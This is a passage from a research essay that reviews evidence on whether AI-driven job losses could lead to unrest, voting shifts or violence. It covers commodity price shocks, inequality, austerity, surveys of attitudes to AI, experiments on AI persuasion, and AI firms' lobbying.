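People remember Ludlow because so many died there. Most coal strikes of the period were less deadly, and the economist Price Fishback has pointed out that killings were rare despite the industry's violent reputation. Choosing famous cases therefore makes violence look like the normal result of economic conflict. Caprettini and Voth avoid this problem within England by including the 86% of parishes that had no riot. But they study only one country at a moment of unusual tension, and they describe unrest caused by technological unemployment as rare so far.

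Employers in all the violent cases also still needed workers. English farmers could thresh with machines in January but needed the same labourers for the harvest, so they had a reason to compromise. Coal companies fought unions so hard because they could not dig coal without miners. An employer that no longer needed workers would not fear a strike, and would have less reason to evict people, spy on them, or hire gunmen to keep them from organising. Losing the leverage of a strike could leave displaced people both angrier and weaker, and none of these cases shows what would happen then.

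Rulers and companies also had to rely on people to use force. After Ludlow, about 80 Colorado guardsmen reportedly refused to board a train to the strike zone, saying they would not fight women and children. The East India Company lost its territories because its own soldiers turned on it. If forces were automated, only the technicians who ran them could refuse.

Violence is less likely now because more people can vote freely. The Luddites, the Swing labourers and the East India Company's Indian subjects had no vote, and mine owners tampered with the Colorado miners' votes. In modern democracies, many people who lose work to automation change how they vote. The historical cases are most relevant where people cannot vote freely or no longer believe that voting works.

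## Statistical studies of economic shocks and unrest

The price that Colombia's coffee growers received fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, largely because Brazil and Vietnam were exporting more coffee. The price of oil, Colombia's largest export, rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005. Colombia was in a civil war, so economists could use these price changes to test how gains and losses of income affect violence.

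### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, compared places that produced a lot of coffee or oil with places that produced little or none. The final version, published in 2013, covers 978 municipalities from 1988 to 2005 and counts guerrilla attacks, paramilitary attacks, clashes and deaths. Because fighting in the coffee region might itself have cut the harvest and raised the price, they used only price movements they could trace to exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. They also used rainfall and temperature to estimate how much coffee each municipality could grow.

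The coffee slump increased guerrilla attacks by 18%, paramilitary attacks by 31%, clashes by 22% and deaths by 14% in the average coffee municipality, relative to other areas. Wages and working hours also fell most where people grew the most coffee, which suggests that violence rose because legal work paid less. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee municipalities, which is evidence against another explanation, that growers switched to coca, the raw material of cocaine, and attracted armed traffickers.

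The oil boom increased violence too, though for a different reason. Paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 14% in the average oil-producing municipality. Local governments there collected more oil revenue, and kidnappings of politicians and community leaders increased. The 2008 draft cites a press report that the mayors of six oil towns had given one paramilitary group control of over half their budgets.

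These results come from a war already under way. Communist guerrillas had been fighting since the 1960s, and the paramilitaries reportedly paid recruits more than the official minimum wage. A coffee picker who lost his job could join an existing armed group for pay, which very few unemployed people in rich democracies could do.

### Why the kind of income matters

Coffee takes many workers to produce and oil takes few, so both results fit the Dal Bós' theory that people fight less when wages are higher and more when there is more wealth to seize. AI could increase the risk of conflict in both ways at once, by cutting wages as the coffee slump did and raising income from capital as the oil boom did.

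The two effects can be combined in the model that Dube and Vargas use, where people leave honest work for armed theft until both pay equally well. If *N* people could work and *F* of them live by theft, together stealing a share *S* of output, the two pay equally when *F*/*S* = *N*/*λ*, where *λ* is the labour share if everyone worked honestly. A lower labour share therefore means more thieves. How many more depends on how quickly stealing gets harder as their number grows. If the stolen share is proportional to the square root of the number of thieves, a fall in *λ* from 60% to 40% would multiply their number by (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25.

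The square root is only an illustration, and the model assumes that thieves can take income from capital as easily as they can take wages. This assumption may have been roughly true of Colombian oil, since paramilitaries drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that people called it "the flute". It is much less true of an AI company's income.

### Forty-six natural experiments

Colombia could be unusual. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, searched 3,346 records for studies of commodity prices and armed conflict. They kept 46 that relied on price changes that local fighting was unlikely to have caused, and could convert the results of 37 to a common scale. The table gives the change in conflict, in standard deviations (a measure of usual fluctuation), when prices rise by one standard deviation.

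| Type of commodity | Number of estimates | Average across these studies | Expected average across similar settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| Several types together | 10 | +0.004 | +0.006 |

Higher farm prices reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it, so commodity prices as a whole had no clear effect. Higher prices for minerals that people dig by hand, such as diamonds from riverbeds, slightly increased conflict even though mining them provides many jobs, probably because armed groups can easily steal and sell them. Large price changes can have large effects, even though the estimates look tiny. Blair and colleagues calculate that a 190% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the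 coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%.

The last column is the most relevant to AI because it allows the effect to differ from place to place. In that column, the farm-price effect is less than half as large and could be due to chance (p = 0.165). The estimated effects also vary so much between settings that higher farm prices would increase conflict in about four out of ten. Some of this variation fits the theory. One study in the collection found that higher banana prices worsened conflict only where bananas grew on large plantations, which need fewer workers.

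### Whether shocks start wars

Most of this research concerns places where armed groups already existed. In a rich democracy without an insurgency, one would have to form first, and the evidence that economic shocks start wars is more disputed.

*Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) used data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and found that price shocks had no effect on the outbreak of conflict, even when the shocks were large and the countries were at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. In a 2011 draft, the two argued that mistakes and a preference for publishing positive results had probably distorted the field. Blair and colleagues later tested for such a preference and found no sign of it in the studies they had collected.

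Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion because he calculated each country's average export price differently. Bazzi and Blattman updated each product's weight as the country's exports changed. But if coffee growers abandon their farms because they expect a war, coffee's share of exports falls, and the average changes even if world prices don't. Ciccone kept the weights fixed and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the farm-price shock reduced the chance of a civil war starting by about 30%. With changing weights, he found no statistically significant effect.

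Fixed weights isolate the effect of prices better, so Ciccone's result is more credible on this question, although it comes from a working paper. The result is a 30% change in a small annual risk. Even in poor countries, most years of falling farm incomes do not lead to civil war.

### How far the comparison with AI reaches

The countries in the studies Blair and colleagues collected were on average 40% as rich as the world as a whole and two thirds more prone to conflict. Their farmers often had no unemployment benefits, and their governments often had little control over the countryside. An American accountant who loses her job to AI has savings, can claim unemployment benefits and does not live near a rebel group.

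Studies of commodity price shocks may be more relevant to poorer countries that sell office work to richer ones. The Philippines has well over a million call-centre workers and a long-running communist insurgency, so a collapse in outsourcing there would resemble the coffee slump more closely than American layoffs would. The comparison is still imperfect, because the call centres are mostly in cities and the insurgents are mostly in the countryside. The government of such a country would also have little power over the foreign AI firms whose products had replaced its workers.

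The comparison with oil is even weaker. Ciccone cites a study of 132 countries between 1962 and 2009 in which rising oil prices increased conflict where the oil was on land but reduced it where the oil was offshore. Rebels can't easily reach an offshore platform, but governments can still tax it. An AI company's profits are more like offshore oil, because rebels could hardly seize them. If so, a boom in AI profits would strengthen whoever controls the state, which could reduce rebellion but also make repression easier.

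### Inequality between people and between groups

AI could also raise inequality without making most people poorer. Early statistical work found little sign that inequality caused civil war. James Fearon and David Laitin studied 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003) and found no significant link between income inequality and the outbreak of war. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found a similar result in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), which covered wars between 1960 and 1999. All four researchers concluded that the conditions that make rebellion feasible, such as poverty and weak government, mattered more than grievances.

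These studies measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. If half of a country's people earn $10,000 and half earn $30,000, its Gini coefficient is 0.25. The figure is the same whether rich and poor families live on the same streets and share a religion, or all the poor belong to one ethnic group and all the rich to another, even though in the second case the poor already have shared organisations and a clear idea of whom to blame. Many poor and war-torn countries also lack reliable income surveys, which makes any real effect harder to find.

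Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch measured inequality between groups instead, in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011). They combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local economic output, and compared each group's income per person with the national average. Between 1991 and 2005, groups much poorer or much richer than the average were more likely to fight the state. People in a rich region may rebel because they resent paying for the rest of the country. The method works best for groups with their own territory and is poorly suited to studying people who live mixed together in cities.

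Henrikas Bartusevičius found in *The Inequality–Conflict Nexus Re-examined* (2014) that inequality of income and education between individuals raised the risk of popular rebellions, in which large numbers of ordinary people take part. Earlier researchers had found no such effect, but he argued that they had mixed several kinds of war together. Popular rebellion is the kind of conflict that people fear from AI, so the earlier findings are less reassuring than they first appear.

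Workers displaced by AI would include translators, clerks and young programmers of every religion and region, so they would not form an ethnic group. The danger would be greater if the losses followed an existing division, for instance if one region collected the profits while another lost its main employers, or if politicians persuaded one group that another had taken the remaining jobs.

Civil war is extremely rare in rich countries, whatever their level of inequality. Fearon and Laitin estimated that a country at the 10th percentile of income had about an 18% chance of a civil war starting within ten years, compared with about 11% at the median and 1% at the 90th percentile. These are averages for the second half of the twentieth century, and they don't establish that wealth itself prevents civil war, because rich countries also tend to have capable police, good roads and long-established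 elections.

Northern Ireland is the best-known exception. About 3,500 people died in three decades of fighting that began in the late 1960s, nearly 500 of them in 1972. The fighting never killed enough people in a year to count as a war, but it was an insurgency in a rich democracy. Catholics had faced discrimination in jobs, housing and local elections, and the dispute over whether the territory should be British or Irish was much older. Economic grievance thus coincided with a division between groups and limits on redress.

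### Budget cuts and disorder

Government spending cuts may provoke more unrest than economic contraction does. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the *New York Times* reported in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. The average country had fewer than 1.4 such events in years when public spending rose, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3% of GDP, and about four when it cut spending by 5% or more.

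After allowing for economic growth and other differences, Ponticelli and Voth found that a spending cut of 2.5% of GDP was associated with 0.16 more events per 10 million people, compared with an average of 0.72. The direct effect of a recession was small. For a country of 10 million people, they predicted 0.11 events if GDP fell by 2% and the government cut spending by 1% of GDP. A 10% fall in GDP with the same spending cut raised the prediction to 0.27, while a spending cut of 10% of GDP with the same 2% fall in GDP raised it to 0.72. Tax increases had almost no effect on unrest.

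A hidden cause could still have produced both the cuts and the unrest. To rule this out, Ponticelli and Voth looked at cuts they could predict from neighbouring countries' cuts the year before, assuming that governments copy one another. They estimated that the same 2.5% cut led to 1.7 more events per 10 million people, about ten times the increase found in the simpler comparison. They suggest that the simpler comparison understates the effect because politicians avoid cuts when they expect unrest. That is plausible, but neighbours' budgets predict a country's own only moderately well, and the large gap between the two estimates makes the true size of the effect very uncertain.

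The unrest in this study is mostly legal protest. Demonstrations, strikes and riots account for most of the link between spending cuts and unrest, while assassinations and attempted coups contribute little. The study defines an anti-government demonstration as a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people. The link appears only in democracies, perhaps because dictatorships prevent people from protesting.

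Judging by this research, strikes, demonstrations and some riots would be likely if AI reduced income-tax revenue and governments responded by cutting benefits. If a government announced the end of a support programme for displaced workers, unrest could begin before anyone lost a payment. French public workers began their largest protests of 1995 just after the government announced its cuts, before most people had felt them.

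### Layoffs, crime and unemployment benefit

In *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (2022), Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio linked individual workers' employment records to criminal court cases from 2009 to 2017. They focused on mass layoffs because a company that sheds much of its workforce is probably not picking out the people most likely to break the law. Workers who lost their jobs became 23% more likely to commit a crime, compared with similar workers who kept theirs. Young workers and those who had held their jobs only briefly accounted for the whole increase. The risk also rose for sons who lived with the laid-off workers.

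The researchers then compared laid-off workers who narrowly qualified for unemployment benefits with those who narrowly missed out. Benefits completely prevented the rise in crime while they lasted, which in Brazil is at most five months, but the effect disappeared once payments stopped.

These were mostly ordinary offences, so the study does not show that unemployed people turn to political violence. Court records also miss unsolved crimes, and the police may watch unemployed young men more closely. But the result is some of the best evidence that relief changes what displaced people do, and it gives reason to doubt that a few months' pay can solve permanent displacement. Patrick Bennett and Amine Ouazad found that job loss also increased crime in Denmark, a rich country with a generous welfare state.

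### How displaced workers vote

The China shock, the loss of American jobs to Chinese competition, is the closest recent parallel to rapid displacement in a rich democracy. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi traced its political effects in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) by comparing areas whose industries competed directly with Chinese goods to areas whose industries did not. They used the rise in Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effects of Chinese growth from those of problems within the United States. Harder-hit areas moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections and more often elected ideologically extreme representatives to Congress.

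*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), by Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, found a similar pattern in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Support for nationalist and radical-right parties grew more in regions with greater exposure to Chinese imports.

Automation has had comparable effects. In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used age, education and other characteristics to estimate which job each person would probably have held before robots spread, because going by current jobs would count a former welder who now drives a van as unaffected. They then measured each person's exposure by combining this estimate with how easily robots could do that job and how fast the country was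 installing them. More exposed voters were more likely to vote for the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration and tradition.

In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if the use of robots had not grown in the years before the election. Autor and his co-authors had made a similar claim about Chinese imports and the same three states. Both claims can be true because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so removing almost any influence in his favour would have changed the result. The evidence that robots and imports moved some votes is much stronger than the evidence that either decided the presidency.

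Cuts in government support can also change how people vote. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), Thiemo Fetzer linked British welfare cuts after 2010 to growing support for the UK Independence Party, and estimated that Britain might have voted to stay in the European Union if the cuts had not been made. However, Ponticelli and Voth cite earlier research in which governments that cut spending did not usually lose votes. The effect probably depends on whom the cuts affect and whether another party campaigns on their behalf.

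People whose jobs AI can do may vote differently from the factory workers whom robots replaced. Those workers were mainly men without degrees in industrial towns, while language models can do much of the work of graduates and office staff in large cities, some of whom have gained from earlier technology. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll found that British workers with mid-level or high education earned more as their industries adopted computers between 1997 and 2017, and that those who benefited became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. If AI reversed those gains, these voters might turn against the government, but they could move to the left as easily as to the radical right.

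Whom people blame for an economic loss seems to matter as much as the loss itself. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. After a financial crisis, the far-right share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. Ordinary recessions, even severe ones, had no such effect. One possible reason is that people see a recession as bad luck but blame a banking crisis on bankers and the politicians who rescue them. A public bailout of heavily indebted AI companies during a wave of layoffs could provoke similar anger.

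### Shocks beyond the range of the data

In rich democracies since 1945, economic shocks have changed votes far more often than they have led to armed conflict. Job losses have also increased crime, and budget cuts have led to street protests. However, none of the shocks studied in these countries removed most people's ability to earn a living, and there are reasons to doubt that the pattern would continue if AI did so.

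Many of these studies compare places or people hit hard by a shock with others hit less hard in the same year. This is a good way to rule out other causes, but it cancels out anything that affects the whole country equally. If AI reduced wages everywhere at once, the resulting anger might not show up as a difference between regions. Relief would also be harder to pay for. During the China shock, areas that prospered paid taxes that helped support the areas that did not, and employers there still wanted workers. After a nationwide loss of work, the money would have to come from the owners of AI, who might have the political influence to refuse.

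In the historical data, countries with high output per person have normally had both well-paid citizens and capable governments, and researchers disagree about which of these prevents civil war. Fearon and Laitin emphasise capable government, which makes rebellion hard. Ciccone's results for farm prices support the other explanation, that people with good earnings have too much to lose. An economy run largely by AI might have record output and a powerful state but a poor majority. If Fearon and Laitin are right, such a country could remain free of civil war, though perhaps through repression. If good earnings are what prevents civil war, the country could be at risk despite its high GDP.

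The Great Depression is the closest rich countries have come to such a shock. Unemployment reached about 25% in the United States in 1933, and American voters replaced their government without an insurgency. In Germany it reached about 30% in 1932. The Nazi share of the vote grew from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, while party militias fought in the streets.

In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013), Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke compared elections in 28 countries and found that long depressions increased support for the far right, with the greatest danger in countries that had little experience of democracy. This suggests that today's older democracies may be at less risk. But a peaceful electoral swing to the far right can precede mass violence as well as replace it. Germany's worst violence was committed by a government that had gained power partly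 through votes.

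## Surveys and experiments on AI, grievance and persuasion

After earlier economic shocks, people's votes seem to have depended partly on whom they blamed. AI has not yet caused mass job losses, but researchers can already ask people what they expect from it and test whether those expectations change what they support.

### Whom people blame

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three other political scientists, reports a November 2023 survey that asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and lose from AI. The questions covered wages, hiring, prices and whether AI would replace workers or help them do their jobs. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people who tend to give the same combination of answers.

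They found four groups, which Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, calls Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains. Complementers expect AI to help workers, and Substituters expect it to replace them. The other two groups are harder to tell apart. Magistro describes Skeptics as doubting AI's promised effects, but the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as lacking decisive views.

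Substituters are more likely to want heavy AI regulation, taxes on automation and limits on immigration. Complementers prefer retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. These beliefs also divide voters along existing party lines. Substituters' support for limits on immigration suggests that people who expect machines to take their jobs won't necessarily turn against the machines' owners. But the researchers asked who would lose without asking who was at fault, and they did so only a year after ChatGPT's release.

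Americans have since become more pessimistic about jobs. In June 2026, 71% of 3,488 adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024 (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). In an October Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, about 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while only 13% saw a big chance that it would create many (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Concern was highest among Democrats, but many Republicans shared it.

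| View in October 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk that AI increases inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Federal government regulates AI too little | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| Opposed to a new data centre in their community | 81% | 76% | 58% |

EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that, of over 1,500 American workers surveyed, 24% called AI a direct threat to their own career and 42% called it a threat to jobs more broadly. Concern for other people's jobs can help a movement form, but few people will risk prison over a loss they expect to happen to someone else.

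Most Americans want the government to act on AI, but many don't trust politicians to do it. In September, 64% of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Yet 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, as did 49% in the October poll. In a 2024 Pew survey, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and a similar share doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. Voters who distrust both the firms and the parties may conclude that an election offers them no redress, although a new candidate would have an obvious opportunity to win their support.

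Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who oppose new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while views of AI overall held steady. This fits Veilleux-Lepage's suggestion that people who can't identify who is responsible direct their anger at something visible. Residents also have ordinary reasons to object to a large building that uses a lot of electricity and water.

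### Whether fear of displacement changes what people support

According to Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), American workers who think automation threatens their job hold more populist attitudes, favour higher income taxes and a more generous basic income, and are more likely to be looking for a union to join. These correlations don't show that fear caused the views, because people who already distrust employers may be quicker to believe that a machine will replace them. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives a warning about automation.

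*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation, and the rest read no statement. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, and a balanced version combined the two.

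Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effect on specific policies is less clear. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution and for constraints on big technology companies, so reading about the subject may itself have raised support. In the paper's discussion, the researchers nevertheless conclude that the statements did not increase demand for either. About two months later, they questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences.

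The pessimistic statement, which warned about lost jobs, had no significant effect on participants' willingness to sign a petition either. They could choose to support one of three real petitions on Change.org. Only the other two statements reduced willingness to sign, by 3 to 3.5 points, so the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one.

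A more personal warning may have a different effect. Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the main task of their occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos changed workers' support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. They also cite experiments in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was AI than when it was offshoring or immigration. This may be because a company that moves its factory abroad is easier to blame than a technology that many employers adopt at once.

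Using AI may change people's policy views without making them more afraid. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and became more positive about the technology, yet they showed greater support for progressive social policy. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that giving Americans and Germans scientific findings about automation made them less concerned, though the effect depended on what they already believed.

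These experiments are better evidence about political messages than about unemployment. Reading a few paragraphs from a fictional politician can't reproduce the effect of a year without wages, and most participants were worried about jobs before they read anything. The small effects suggest that a politician would struggle to start a revolt by talking about AI while most people still have work, but they are much weaker evidence of how people would respond to the same speech after losing their jobs.

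### Why polls overstate support for violence

Surveys from before 2022 estimated that between 8% and 40% of Americans supported political violence. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) argues that much of this support came from the way researchers asked. Earlier surveys often asked whether violence was justified without saying what kind, so one person might have pictured a shove at a protest and another an assassination. The 2022 study described specific attacks instead, and its median estimate was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in existing research (quoted in Defusing American Anger's *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*).

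Inattentive answers also inflated estimates of support for violence. Many earlier surveys had no "don't know" option and offered five answers, four of which counted as accepting some violence, so someone who clicked at random would appear to support violence 80% of the time. If 3% of attentive people support violence and one respondent in five answers at random, such a survey would report support of about 18% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 3%), six times the true figure. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* notes that disengaged respondents did report more support for violence in the experiments.

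Some researchers whose surveys were criticized replied that people's answers still varied with the partisan context. Random clicking would not produce that pattern, so the point is fair. But it concerns what kind of people support violence, and it doesn't justify the highest estimates of how many do.

In *Support for Violence in the U.S* (2025), a preliminary study of 502 Americans, Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University used an AI interviewer to ask people what they had in mind when they answered questions about violence. Almost 15% said violence could sometimes be justified, but they gave examples such as the American Revolution and the French Resistance. Only about 3% were thinking of the United States today, Kennedy writes in TribLive, and nearly everyone regarded violence as a last resort after peaceful methods had failed. People who believe that firms control the government may also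 believe that peaceful methods have failed.

Even 3% of American adults would be nearly 8 million people, far more than have ever attacked anyone for political reasons. In the petition experiment, about 43% of participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did, which shows that far more people may approve of an action than take it, even when it is harmless. Part of that drop may be because the link came at the very end of the survey.

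Approval of violence can matter even when those who approve never act. The Luddites lasted as long as they did partly because their neighbours didn't report them, and a modern armed group would benefit from the same silence. Americans tend to overestimate their political opponents' support for violence, according to More in Common's *From Our Archives* (2026). Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) found in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* that correcting this belief made people less supportive of violence themselves. Polls that exaggerate support for violence could therefore do some harm by convincing each side that the other is ready to fight.

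### Whether AI could win consent for its owners

If AI firms could talk people out of their grievances, the firms would have less need to compensate those people and the state would have less need to repress them. The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become is from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

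All the human persuaders except the ordinary survey workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
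| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

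AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI limited to human speed and length did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion also depended more on how many factual claims a persuader made than on how many were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A company defending its record could therefore gain from making many claims, even if some were wrong.

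When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

Influence over a whole population also depends on how many people a chatbot reaches. If a tenth of the public had one such conversation, average agreement would rise by about 1.3 points at first and only 0.2 points ten months later. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation, and most voters don't go to a chatbot for political advice. Labow reports that in September 2026, 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide how to vote. But a chatbot that people use every day could repeat its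 message many times, which could have a much larger long-term effect than one conversation.

In the experiments, nobody argued the other side. A voter who hears a chatbot's case against a tax on AI firms will also hear from politicians, journalists and perhaps a colleague who has just lost her job. Opponents of the firms can use persuasive AI too, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that it could help small campaigns compete with richer rivals. They also point out that the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models can be used to argue for, so these companies could gain influence even if everyone had equal access.

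The experiment that most closely resembles a firm defending its own industry was about social media. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. Because the assistant didn't have to argue with anyone, people may have been less guarded than they would be with an advertisement.

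Persuading someone to accept the loss of their livelihood should still be harder than changing their mind about a policy that barely affects them. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and people who have lost their jobs know a lot about unemployment. Public opinion so far doesn't suggest that chatbots are winning consent for their makers, since Americans became more pessimistic about AI and jobs between 2024 and 2026 even as chatbots became part of daily life.

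## The record of AI firms' influence on governments

AI companies don't need the public's consent if officials give them what they want anyway. There is plenty of evidence that the companies try to influence governments, but it is much harder to find a policy that would clearly have been different without their efforts.

### Studies of how firms seek influence

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to catalogue the methods AI firms use to influence governments. Seven experts met every week for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. The paper lists 27 "capture mechanisms" in five categories, based on those discussions and on research into the tobacco, oil and drug industries.

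| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations, economic threats |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move to AI firms or own shares in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting industry standards, recruiting small firms to oppose a rule |
| Evasion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading laws, retaliating against whistleblowers, bribery |
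| Influence on knowledge and debate | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down risks |

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a set of 100 the experts had collected, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two researchers read each article separately, then resolved their disagreements. They recorded 249 instances and found at least one mechanism in every article except 11 from Reuters. Influence on debate and evasion of law were the most common categories. About half of the articles also contained an argument justifying the firms' behaviour, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

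These counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. People moving between government and industry appear in 24% and 5% respectively. The counts also depend on the two readers' judgement. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen identical mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

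Birhane and colleagues also define capture very broadly. Breaking copyright law doesn't give a company control over the people who write the rules. An official who repeats an industry's argument may have heard it from a lobbyist or believed it all along. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat the situation as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than their counts support.

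For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 insiders with expertise in American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. Most worried that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Insiders know about private conversations that newspapers never report, but they may overestimate the importance of meetings they attended. The interviews also predate heavy election spending by AI companies and their investors.

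Comparing successive drafts of a rule comes closer to measuring companies' influence. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies helped to draft. The analysis found that each draft weakened the protections for human rights until they became optional. But some governments also wanted lighter rules. In late 2023 France and Germany had opposed strict requirements for such models, partly to help their own AI companies. Lobbying may have contributed to France's position, since its former digital minister, Cédric O, had become a shareholder in the French AI firm Mistral and was advising it. It is very difficult to separate the government's own view from the company's influence.

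### Lobbying in Washington

American companies have to report what they spend lobbying Congress and federal agencies. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent $24.4 million in 2024.

These amounts are tiny for companies of this size. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. Lobbying could still have a substantial effect, since the totals may be low only because access is cheap. The reports also leave out most of what companies spend on research grants, advertising and think tanks.

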